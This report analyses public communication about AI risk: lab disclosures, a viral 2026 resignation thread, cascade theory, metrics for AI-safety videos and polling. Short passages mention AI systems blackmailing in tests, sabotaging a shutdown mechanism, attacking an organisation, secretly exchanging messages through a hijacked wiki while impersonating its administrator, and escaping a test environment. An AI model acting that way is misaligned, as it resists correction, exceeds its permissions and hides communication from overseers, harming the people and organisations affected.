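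Goldman (2025) raised this possibility in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, within days of the blackmail headlines. Anthropic had faced a backlash on social media, and some people said the results would make users distrust the model and the company. Publishing evidently hurt Anthropic, though nobody appears to have shown that it lost customers. Distortion only partly explains the backlash, since someone who understood every condition of the whistleblowing test might still not want a model that could email the police.

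Companies were also criticized for disclosing too little. Goldman noted that critics had attacked OpenAI in April 2025 for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card. Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model, and an expert on AI governance called it "meager". A company can't stop outsiders from testing a model that anyone can use. That May, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. Anthropic's blackmail study a month later included models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and others, so those companies appeared in the results without having published anything alarming themselves.

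A company can protect itself better by staying silent when only its staff can see what happened. For example, outsiders could not have watched the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, and had to rely largely on OpenAI's account. If fear of headlines makes companies less open about anything, it is most likely to be incidents like this one.

The prediction that companies would publish less has not come true so far, at least by volume. OpenAI's missing system card and Google's late one came before the backlash against Anthropic, so the backlash can't have caused them. Anthropic's cards have since more than doubled in length, and the company has reported its models' unauthorised actions against real organisations. OpenAI also publishes long cards.

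A longer card isn't necessarily more candid, however. The reassuring headline that Simula criticised in one of Anthropic's cards is what one might expect from a company that feared the news coverage. And nobody outside the companies knows which results they decided not to publish.

The law now limits how much the largest developers can leave out. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report with each new one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Developers can withhold trade secrets and sensitive security details. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers to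 assess the most serious risks of their most capable models and report serious incidents, but much of the detail goes to regulators, not the public.

A developer could probably comply with both laws without mentioning a test in which a model blackmails a fictional engineer. Publishing such tests is still largely voluntary, and so is explaining them on X, as Bowman did. Researchers who saw what happened to the whistleblowing post may leave the next explanation to the press office. That would be a loss even if the system card stayed just as long. But some researchers, such as Lynch and colleagues in 2026, have kept publishing and write more carefully.

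## Why some warnings reach millions

Some people at AI companies warn the public about AI when they resign. These warnings usually get little attention outside the field, but in September 2026 one by Jacob Coxon, a little-known 27-year-old researcher, reached a huge audience within a day.

### Coxon's thread

Coxon had worked on pre-training at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He announced his resignation in a seven-post thread on X on 8 September. In the first post he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

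In the second post he predicted that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power. In the third he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who spoke carefully to the press admitted their fear in private. He thought many people at OpenAI carried on because they had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. In the fifth post he objected to anyone starting such a gamble from "a private company's Slack".

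Coxon was more hopeful in the sixth post. He thought the Hugging Face attack had made it easier for American companies to agree to slow down, though preventing a global race might require something as drastic as a temporary ban on improving AI models. He ended by asking researchers at AI companies whether they should stay quiet or call for different conditions.

Within hours of Coxon's statement, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and estimated the likelihood of a catastrophe, which Coxon had not done. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes Hubinger's own estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans as ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

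Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". The blogger paddo (2026) adds in *I Agree With Jacob* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution", and that two of OpenAI's safety staff said in a personal capacity that the companies should slow down.

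The *Wall Street Journal* had an exclusive interview with Coxon, who spoke to other news organisations the same day. Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026) reported that the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. By 11 September, the celebrity news site TMZ had covered the story in *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026).

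Politicians responded within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development, which paddo notes he had started before the thread. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

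On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and the next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". As paddo points out, they agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, but Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training.

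The warning changed as people repeated it. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed Hubinger's number to Coxon and made its date about six years earlier, because Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036 and Coxon's "end of the decade" is around 2030. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, worried more about people leaving out the word "could", which turns a possible outcome into a deadline. Predicting extinction by a given date requires several further arguments, since dangerous AI might exist by 2030 without anyone deploying it, or without it getting past every safeguard.

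### What 169 million views means

X counts a view roughly every time a post appears on a user's screen. One person can account for several views, and scrolling past a post without reading it also counts as a view.

Coxon's first post had 104 million views on 9 September, according to Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, and over 150 million by the next afternoon, according to Forlini. The post had 167 million views when Geudens (2026) reproduced it on 12 September in *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'*. It had 169 million the next day and the same number on 15 September, when Osterhout (2026) reproduced it in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*. Nearly all the views therefore came in the first four days, as one would expect in a feed that drops older posts.

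Lichtenberg wrote that "over 100 million accounts on X" showed that the Overton window had opened, meaning that people could now safely express a once-fringe view in politics. But the figure counted views, which can include several from the same account and don't show agreement. The post had 791,000 likes by 15 September, or about one for every 214 views.

Most of those views were also of the first post alone. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows that the third post, about what insiders believe, had 24.1 million views on 10 September. The first post had more than six times as many by then. Even fewer people probably reached the sixth post, in which Coxon was optimistic about coordination.

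Objections spread even less. The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied that he was surprised Coxon could be so certain "after six weeks on the job". Osterhout shows this reply with 20,300 views, about one for every 8,300 views of Coxon's first post. The objection wasn't especially good, because Coxon had also worked at OpenAI, but it did point to how little time he had spent at Anthropic, which his first post obscured. Coxon wrote that he had spent three years at the two companies. He joined Anthropic in July 2026, according to a report that paddo cites, though paddo also says he was there for four months, which doesn't fit that date.

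### Four warnings compared

People had been leaving AI companies with similar warnings for years. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the risks. A year later Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had helped lead a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. The table compares his resignation post with three posts from 2026.

| Warning | Main message | Views |
|---|---|---|
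| Jan Leike, leaving OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, leaving Anthropic, 9 February 2026 | The world is in peril from AI and other crises | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Matt Shumer, head of a small AI company, 10 February 2026 | AI will soon disrupt many people's jobs | 76.5 million in about two days |
| Jacob Coxon, leaving Anthropic, 8 September 2026 | AI companies are gambling with people's lives | Over 150 million in about two days, then 169 million |

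After two days, Coxon's post had roughly 150 times as many views as Sharma's, although both men had left the same company over the dangers of AI. According to SFist (2026), Sharma wrote about a series of connected crises and his own frustrations, and said he was going to study poetry. Coxon's first post was much easier for a newspaper to turn into a headline.

Shumer's essay, "Something Big Is Happening", is the most useful comparison because he published it a day after Sharma's letter. He compared the moment to February 2020, when a few people were warning about Covid-19. He wrote that he could now describe a program in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and come back to finished work. Shumer told *New York Magazine* that he had used AI to help edit the essay, and some readers criticised him for it.

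Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, accused Shumer of spreading gloom when AI was giving ordinary people new abilities. Shumer had said he didn't mean to scare anyone. They replied that anyone who opens an essay by mentioning a pandemic that killed millions must expect to frighten people. That point is hard to dispute, though both work for the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation of new technology.

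### Possible explanations

Public worry about AI had grown by September. Lichtenberg reports that in February and March 2026 a majority of Americans opposed data centres for the first time. In a later poll, 64% of respondents said that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about the price of electricity. AI systems had also caused alarming incidents, and Moody (2026) counted three major ones in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*. News of the latest had come out days before the thread. OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages, and had imitated its administrator's username with a Cyrillic letter. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert compares all this to the drying of ground that had been too damp to burn, though people had been striking matches for years.

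The public mood may explain why warnings could spread further in September than in 2024. It doesn't explain why Shumer's essay got more than 70 times as many views as Sharma's letter in the same week of February, when the public was equally worried. In July, after opinion had turned and two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow development. Lichtenberg doesn't think that letter had the same effect either. To test this explanation, one would need to check whether similar posts by other AI researchers also got many more views in September than in February. If only Coxon's did, the public mood can't be the main reason.

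The author's standing explains even less. Hinton has a Nobel Prize, Leike had helped to lead a team, and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the July letter. Coxon was a junior researcher who didn't work on safety. Perhaps this helped him, because someone who builds models may seem to have less reason to exaggerate their dangers than someone whose job is to study them. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) also reports that he left two months before he would have received his Anthropic stock. That is a good reason to think he was sincere, but few people who saw the first post can have known about it.

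According to paddo, the thread spread widely because colleagues agreed with it. Staff at the companies had met earlier resignations with silence, but this time Hubinger, the head of alignment science, agreed in public and gave a numerical estimate. This gave journalists a second, better story, because he still worked there. But Hubinger may have brought the thread its huge audience, or he may have replied because it was already spreading fast. The earliest published view count doesn't show which happened, because it dates from the day after the thread, when he had already replied. Hourly counts for the first night would show whether growth sped up after his post. Shumer, though, had no such endorsement and still got 76.5 million views in two days.

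X's ranking software probably enlarged any early advantage, because it favours posts that it predicts will get replies and reposts. Coxon's first post had nearly 20,000 replies and 164,000 reposts by 15 September. But the software also ranked Sharma's post, so it can't account for the difference alone. X could help clarify the software's effect by publishing how many views came from recommendations to people who didn't follow Coxon, and how many came from reposts by accounts the viewers followed. It could also estimate how many views the post would have had in a chronological feed.

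The remaining explanation is chance. A popular account may happen to repost one message in its first ten minutes and not repost an equally good one. We can't judge the role of chance from a single success, because people can always find features afterwards that seem to explain it. A better test would collect several hundred warnings on the day they appeared and try to predict the size of their audiences from their authors, timing and early supporters. If the predictions were poor, luck would probably explain much of the difference in audience size. Lambert thinks nobody, including Coxon, knew the thread would spread so far.

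A worried public and Hubinger's quick reply both probably helped. But Shumer's success suggests that a warning can spread widely without a resignation or the support of insiders, and I see nothing in the public record that would have let anyone predict on 7 September which warning would do so.

### Was it a coordinated campaign?

Three days after the thread, *The Birth of a Panic* (Thorne, 2026) described an "orchestrated launch" of a panic about AI. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, by the AI researcher Goertzel (2026), argued that Coxon had feared AI long before joining the companies and that a network of effective altruists had helped him choose his timing. In October, a student newspaper published *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), which alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists in Silicon Valley to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown.

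Some coordination took place. According to paddo, sceptics found that the *Wall Street Journal* published its story 18 minutes before Coxon's thread, and that three AI policy accounts quote-posted the thread within 15 minutes. This looks like an embargo, where a journalist gets a story early and agrees not to publish it before a certain time. Companies announce products the same way. Lambert guesses that Coxon also told safety groups about his plans in group chats and asked them to share the thread. He calls the episode "opportunistic media coordination" and doesn't think it was a mass political campaign.

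It also looked planned because Daniel Kokotajlo's interview with Joe Rogan came out on the same day. The timing may have been a coincidence, and messages between the people involved would be better evidence than the date.

People who accuse Coxon of coordination often conflate three claims: that he arranged press coverage, that his allies agreed to promote the thread, and that a network invented a danger its members don't believe in. There is good evidence for the first, some for the second and hardly any for the third. Even Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt.

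Coverage arranged in advance can't fully explain the thread's reach. In February, Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation from OpenAI in a *New York Times* opinion piece, which required at least as much planning but evidently didn't get a reaction like the one Coxon got. The comparison is imperfect because Hitzig's subject was advertising in ChatGPT. A fairer test would compare many resignations with and without an exclusive story.

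Goertzel's argument matters because, if Coxon already expected a catastrophe before he joined OpenAI, his resignation is weaker evidence that he saw something alarming there. The argument doesn't affect the statements of Hubinger and the others, who were describing their own views.

### Information cascades

Once a warning is popular, its popularity can persuade more people. Belief can then spread in a cascade, in which people rely more on others' visible reactions than on their own evidence.

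Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each person has one private piece of evidence that points the right way two times in three. People give their opinions one at a time. They can see earlier opinions but not the evidence behind them, and anyone who is exactly undecided follows their own evidence.

| Person | Own evidence suggests | Odds that the claim is true | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
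| Ana | True | 2 to 1 | True |
| Ben | True | 4 to 1 | True |
| Carla | False | 2 to 1 | True |
| Dan | False | 2 to 1 | True |

Ana has only her own evidence, so for her the odds are 2 to 1. Ben can work out what Ana's evidence was, and his own doubles the odds to 4 to 1. Carla's evidence is against the claim and halves the odds to 2 to 1, which still favours the claim, so she agrees with Ana and Ben. She would have given the same opinion whatever her evidence was, so Dan learns nothing from her opinion. He and everyone after him are in the same position as Carla.

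All four people say the claim is true, although two of them have evidence against it. If another thousand people agree, their agreement will still reflect only Ana's and Ben's evidence.

Carla and Dan are being reasonable. Under these assumptions, a cascade settles on the right answer 80% of the time, because two correct pieces of evidence in a row are four times as likely as two wrong ones. Someone who ignored everyone else would be right only 67% of the time. But a cascade leaves nearly all of the group's evidence unused. If 101 people wrote down their own evidence before hearing anyone's opinion, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

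Real people don't give their opinions one at a time in a fixed order, and they can ask each other for reasons. Sharing reasons is the easiest way to stop a cascade. Carla could have changed Dan's mind by telling him her evidence, whereas a like or a repost conveys no reasons.

Lichtenberg also applies the idea of an availability cascade, from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In such a cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep coming across it, and then they repeat it, so others come across it more often too. Unlike Carla, they don't have to reason about anyone else's evidence. After a week of headlines about extinction, the danger comes to mind easily, and people tend to take this as a sign that it is likely.

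A cascade of the kind Kuran and Sunstein describe can spread a true warning as easily as a mistaken one, so calling the reaction to Coxon a cascade doesn't refute him. His warning also isn't more credible than Sharma's because it got 169 million views.

It is harder to tell whether his colleagues were part of a cascade. Hubinger, Marks and Benton had their own experience of Anthropic to draw on, but they work at the same company and probably discuss the same arguments. If one independent expert's agreement doubled the odds that Coxon's fears are justified, three independent experts would multiply them by eight. Three people who all relied on the same internal discussions might do little more than double them. Lambert thinks such shared influences are strong, and writes that staff at the leading companies work with "a religious energy" that distorts their judgement.

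According to paddo, Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, in which people who have kept an opinion to themselves reveal it once others do. This seems to fit what happened inside the companies better than an information cascade, in which people hide what they know by agreeing with others. Coxon had written that people there hid their fears, and several colleagues then expressed theirs in public. The same thread could have set off a preference cascade among researchers and an information cascade among people who knew nothing about AI. Telling them apart would require knowing what people believed before they saw the thread, for example from anonymous surveys.

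### Whether the episode helped the debate

Lambert argued in Interconnects that the episode was "very bad for the AI ecosystem". He takes several risks seriously, including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the misuse of biology, but thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing. He fears that the most extreme version of the argument has reached the public first, and that supporters of faster development will therefore dismiss all safety work as a delusion, leaving little room for people who worry about AI but don't expect it to kill everyone.

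Lambert also complained that people use "existential risk" for very different outcomes, though he credited Hubinger with writing plainly about killing all humans. Marks had referred less plainly to "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what could be similarly bad. Some people would answer that permanently losing control of the future might be, but a probability is hard to interpret when it is attached to a phrase that covers both outcomes. Benthall was also suspicious of the timing, because AI companies were about to sell shares to the public.

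Lambert acknowledges that he feels exposed as a supporter of open models, because governments may restrict them if fear of AI grows. One of his readers thought he was too calm and argued that the Hugging Face attack had already shown a substantial risk of losing control of AI, even without the rapid self-improvement that Lambert doubts.

Other critics wanted more facts. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting" and thought frightening people without examples of negligence would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not really blowing the whistle, because he had revealed no private information about either company's practices (Forlini quotes both). This is a fair description of the thread, in which Coxon named no project that a regulator could stop and no decision that an executive should have made differently.

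The argument for the thread is that it revealed what people inside the companies think. Outsiders had often suspected that talk of extinction was a kind of advertising. After the thread, a senior employee wrote under his own name that his work might contribute to killing everyone and that his employer had no plan to prevent it. Stanciuc emphasises that this was neither a leak nor a remark taken out of context. People who may have to live with the consequences have a strong claim to know this, whether or not Hubinger's estimate is reliable.

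Stanciuc and paddo both note that Hubinger's estimate is a personal judgement, not a measurement. It is much better evidence of what he believes than of what AI will do, and many of the arguments that followed confused the two. Someone could accept everything Coxon wrote about his colleagues' fears and still agree with Lambert that the fears are exaggerated.

Even the claim about colleagues is only partly confirmed. Coxon wrote of "the people building AI", but only a handful supported him in public, and those who disagreed had less reason to post. Lambert believes a substantial group at the leading companies agrees with Coxon, but isn't sure it is a majority. An anonymous survey asking every technical employee for the probability of human extinction by 2030, and separately by 2036, would be much better evidence of their views than another resignation.

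Forlini sees an advantage in Coxon's lack of detail, even though it made the warning less useful to lawmakers. Other employees may find it easier to admit their worries if they don't also have to prove that their company did something wrong.

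## Reach compared with effect

The 169 million views of Coxon's first post measure how widely X displayed it, not how many people read, believed or acted on it. People often treat a statistic about one of these as a measure of another.

| Statistic | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Views on X | How often X showed a post | Whether anyone read it |
| Newsletter subscribers | How many people signed up | Whether they open the emails |
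| Minutes watched | How long a video played | Whether viewers paid attention or agreed |
| Poll answers | What people say they believe | How firmly they believe it, and what persuaded them |
| Reposts | A small action | Whether the person read or believed the post |
| Emails to politicians | A larger action | Whether any politician changed course |
| Citations | How often researchers refer to a paper | Whether they read it closely or accepted it |

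### The price of a viewer-minute

GiveWell is an organisation that ranks charities by how much good they do per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried something similar for online video about AI safety. They scored each channel with this formula:

score = (views × length × share watched × audience weight × fidelity weight × message weight) / cost

The first three terms give the number of viewer-minutes, each of which is one minute of video watched by one person. Abramovitch and Chen used a script to collect video views and lengths from YouTube, and assumed that people watched 33% of each video unless the creator had sent better data. They included the value of creators' unpaid time in the costs.

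The three weights are matters of judgement. The audience weight is 1 for a person picked at random from the world and higher for people with more influence. Abramovitch suggested that it might reach a billion for an audience of only the American president. The fidelity weight reflects how well a minute of video conveys something important, with the average Robert Miles video set at 1. The message weight ranges from −1, for the opposite of what the scorer wants viewers to hear, to 1, for exactly what the scorer wants.

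Miles's own channel had about 31.6 million viewer-minutes. Abramovitch guessed that Miles's roughly ten years of making videos had cost $100,000 a year, or $1 million in all. That is 31.6 viewer-minutes per dollar before any weighting, roughly three times what a dollar would buy by paying people the world's average wage to watch.

Miles scored 379 with an audience weight of 12. He would have scored 126 with the weight of 4 given to Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers. The judgement about who was watching therefore tripled his score, even though the videos, minutes and money were the same.

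The viewing time and cost were uncertain too. Miles replied that he had received only about $300,000 in grants and that his channel's records showed 46.4 million minutes watched. His videos for Computerphile, a computer science channel, added an estimated 97.3 million minutes. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles had given up. The table shows viewer-minutes per dollar under different assumptions.

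| Minutes counted | Cost | No weights | Audience weight 4 | Audience weight 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31.6 million (first estimate) | $1 million | 31.6 | 126 | 379 |
| 46.4 million (channel records) | $1 million | 46.4 | 186 | 557 |
| 46.4 million | $300,000 | 155 | 619 | 1,856 |
| 143.7 million (with Computerphile) | $300,000 | 479 | 1,916 | 5,747 |

The highest weighted score is about 45 times the lowest, and someone could make a reasonable case for either.

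Abramovitch chose the weight of 12 after asking roughly 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers. Everyone mentioned Miles, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. But Abramovitch met nearly all of the 50 at a San Francisco venue and a regular social event, and Miles was one of the first to make such videos. Miles's fame among people already close to the field is some evidence that his audience is valuable, but it is weak evidence that the audience is exactly three times as valuable as another channel's.

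### One creator, scored at 18 or 389

Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips about AI safety on TikTok, objected that Abramovitch and Chen had given his account a score of 18 when it should have been 389. Part of the gap came from their estimate of minutes watched, which they had based on the number of views and which Trazzi said was too low by a factor of ten.

They also disagreed about cost. Trazzi counted $8,000 for four weeks of grant-funded work. Abramovitch counted all 13 weeks since the first clip at the same rate, or $26,000, arguing that creators can't work unpaid forever and that anyone could otherwise improve their score by not paying themselves. Trazzi then agreed to use $26,000 and supplied a figure of 4.15 million minutes, which gives 160 minutes per dollar. Better data accounted for most of the difference, and the rest depended on whether unpaid work counts as a cost.

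The score also depends on how the minutes are weighted. Abramovitch and Chen gave the TikTok account a total weight of about 0.1, while Trazzi first proposed 2, which assumed a fidelity weight of 0.9. Another commenter doubted that anything on TikTok deserved a fidelity weight that high, and Trazzi halved it, lowering the total to about 1. With the corrected minutes, the account scores about 16 with Abramovitch and Chen's weight and 160 with Trazzi's revised weight.

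The share of each video that people watch matters most for podcasts, because they are long. Trazzi reported that viewers watched 12% of his most popular podcasts on average, not 33%. For a two-hour episode with 10,000 views, that reduces the total from 396,000 viewer-minutes to 144,000. Abramovitch and Chen had also counted all the views of the Future of Life Institute's YouTube channel, about 17 million, as views of its podcast, which had closer to one million.

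These corrections are one argument for publishing the estimate. Creators who saw a wrong number about themselves had a strong reason to correct it, and Abramovitch and Chen published early for roughly this reason. But the same creators also had a reason to argue for weights that flattered them, and nobody could check the weights against a record.

### Are minutes the right unit?

The formula counts every minute equally, regardless of who is watching or how much they have already seen. One critic would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than four million watch an hour, but the formula scores the hour slightly higher, at 240 million minutes to 200 million. Abramovitch was unsure about that choice but would have preferred the hour if five or six million people watched it, arguing that hardly anyone acts because of a one-minute video.

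Michael Dickens, another commenter, recalculated the ranking using views per dollar instead of minutes per dollar. Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217 views per dollar, six times as many as the next channel. Abramovitch and Chen had observed that short videos were not among the most cost-effective, but this was largely because they counted minutes. Counting views also skews the ranking, in favour of short videos.

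Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, said that advertisers pay roughly 10 to 100 times less per view for short videos than for long ones. Advertisers have a financial interest in what viewers do next, so this difference supports Abramovitch's view, although willingness to buy something after a video may not resemble willingness to change career.

Another commenter said that counting viewer-minutes is like counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the people who avoid malaria. Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, proposed counting the actions viewers take. The channel Siliconversations made a video solely to get viewers to email their representatives about AI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A Rational Animations video, also made with the campaign group ControlAI, had 1.4 million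 views but apparently led to far fewer emails.

This is the clearest case in the discussion of a small audience doing more than a large one. Trazzi's remedy was to multiply the weighted views by the number of successful requests for action per view. He recognised that this measure could be short-sighted, because a video that asks for nothing would score zero even if it led someone to become a safety researcher. Counting actions also doesn't measure their effect, since the 2,000 emails may not have influenced a single politician.

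80,000 Hours has been unusually frank about how little it knows. Its first two long videos, one on the *AI 2027* scenario and one on xAI's chatbot Grok, had 8.9 million and 2.7 million views by December 2025. On average, people watched 29% of the first and 35% of the second, so the assumption of 33% was about right for videos of this kind. Including staff time, an hour of viewing cost $0.11 for the first video and $0.39 for the second.

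80,000 Hours estimated that an hour of video was worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour spent reading its website. Viewers pay less attention than readers and are less likely to be the people it most wants to reach, but they are less likely to have found it some other way. The equivalent of one reading hour therefore cost between $0.33 and $33 for the first video, and between $1.17 and $117 for the second. The organisation said that even the pessimistic estimates compare well with other programmes it considers worthwhile. It had no good data on who was watching or whether the videos changed anyone's behaviour. When a reader asked what it was trying to achieve, the team replied that it had not yet settled on a final measure.

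### Do tweets earn citations?

Researchers are an easier audience to study because they leave a record of what they use. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied two large X accounts that post new AI papers, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki. They paired 6,890 papers that AK had shared, and 955 that Komatsuzaki had shared, with papers that neither account had shared. The two papers in each pair came from the same conference or journal in the same year, covered similar topics, and had similar numbers of authors with similar citation records.

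The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for the matched papers. Those Komatsuzaki shared had a median of 31, compared with 12. The two accounts shared half of their papers within a day of release, so they could not simply have picked papers that were already popular. But someone who reads new papers every day may be good at guessing which will become popular.

To check this, Weissburg and colleagues compared the scores that conference reviewers had given the papers and found no clear difference, but only 939 of the 7,222 pairs had scores. They then used the scores to correct for hidden differences between the papers, assuming that whatever made a paper attractive to the accounts would affect its reviews and its citations equally. This correction reduced the estimated effect of sharing but did not eliminate it.

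The assumption is doubtful. A paper with a catchy idea or a famous company behind it may attract citations without impressing reviewers, and the correction would then remove too little. Reviewers may also have seen the posts before scoring the papers, in which case the correction would remove too much.

A randomized trial avoids the problem because it selects the papers to promote at random. Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024) ran one in the life sciences, described in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*. They drew five recent papers at random from each of 11 journals each month. A scientist with a large Twitter following tweeted about one of the five in their usual style, but not the other four. They did this ten times per journal, for a total of 110 tweeted papers.

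The tweets clearly got people to look at the papers. On average, Twitter displayed each tweet 2,973 times, and 18 people clicked through to the paper. In the five journals with download data, downloads on the day of the tweet were 3.9 times as high as for the other papers. Three years later, the tweeted papers had 7% more citations in one database and 12% more in another, but differences this small could easily be due to chance, so there was no clear sign that the tweets got researchers to use the papers.

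The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Branch and colleagues calculated that they would have needed at least 330 tweeted papers to detect an increase of 12%, and 770 to detect one of 7%. But the trial would almost certainly have detected an increase as large as the 71% gap between AK's papers and their matches.

*A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* covers 177 papers, about half of which got a single post from the journal's account. After two years, the promoted papers had an average of 5.35 citations and the others 7.09, a difference that could be due to chance. The posts did not increase visits or downloads either.

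Branch and colleagues explain that some earlier trials had found benefits. In a trial of 694 cardiology papers, the promoted ones got 12% more citations, but readers also had free access to them for a day, and a critic's reanalysis found that the difference could be due to chance. A trial of surgery papers found a much larger effect, which another reanalysis disputed. The best evidence for promotion comes from a headache journal's campaign of press releases, graphics and posts on many sites, which raised citations of 24 papers by 11–19%, depending on the database.

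None of these trials tested AI papers, and AI researchers rely on X much more than surgeons do. AK also has a different role from a scientist who mentions a paper once a month, because many people use the account to decide what to read. Such an account may well have an effect, but the matched comparison probably overstates it. AK could test this by choosing 400 papers worth sharing and posting 200 of them at random.

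### Changed careers and changed minds

The three people who credited Miles are among the few examples of changed careers in the discussion of video. Trazzi, who hosts the *Inside View* podcast, has also met several people in safety research or training programmes who said they had discovered the field through it. These accounts are believable, but they leave out people who watched the same videos and went into other careers.

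Abramovitch thinks people often need one to three years of contact with a set of ideas before they change career. During that time they may read a forum, subscribe to newsletters and listen to dozens of podcasts, then name whichever they remember best when asked what influenced them. A survey of people entering the field could reduce this problem by asking for every source they used and which ones they would have found anyway. It should also include people who considered the field and chose something else.

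Commenting on Abramovitch and Chen's estimate, the founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about threats to humanity's existence, offered a more direct measure of how many people had changed their minds. The group surveyed people who had seen articles or videos about AI and found that an average of 22% changed their minds about whether AI was an existential risk. It used audience figures to estimate that its media work had persuaded about 1.8 million people.

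The first figure is much better evidence than a view count. The second is weaker because it implies an audience of about eight million, and the founder admitted that the audience figures, mostly based on newspaper circulation, might be too high. Survey participants have presumably looked at the article, whereas most people who buy a newspaper skip most of it.

### Polls before and after September 2026

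Long-running polls do not suggest that the growth of these channels has steadily made Americans more worried about AI. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who said yes rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, in the months after ChatGPT came out, and was still 52% in June 2026.

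Fear that AI will end humanity has changed more than general concern about AI. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives had this fear in 2023, compared with 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives by about September 2026. This polarization makes it less likely that reach alone explains the change, because conservatives also heard about AI during those years.

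Coxon's thread on 8 September 2026 reached a very large audience, but the best polling comparison is a weak test of its effect. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published three weeks later, found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Coxon had warned about extinction, and someone could become much more afraid of that without changing their mind about AI's effect on their daily life.

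Other polls suggest that worry did increase. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a survey from 18–21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings. But YouGov (2025) had already found that fear of AI ending the human race was growing, long before Coxon was known outside the field. The thread may have sped up a change that had other causes.

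Comparing polls from different companies may not be a reliable way to fill the gaps. In a YouGov survey from about March 2026, 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) eight days after the thread.

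| Poll | Date in 2026 | What people were answering | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | About March | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| Jain | May–June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Common Dreams | September | Afraid that AI could end humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University | September | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

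The questions with "could" were bound to get more agreement than Jain's, because a person can be concerned that something could happen while thinking it unlikely. Fear appears to have more than doubled over the summer, but the polls can't show how much of the difference came from September's events and how much from the wording.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. That is closer to Amodei's position than to the temporary ban Coxon had raised, but without earlier answers to the same question, it is impossible to tell whether either man persuaded anyone.

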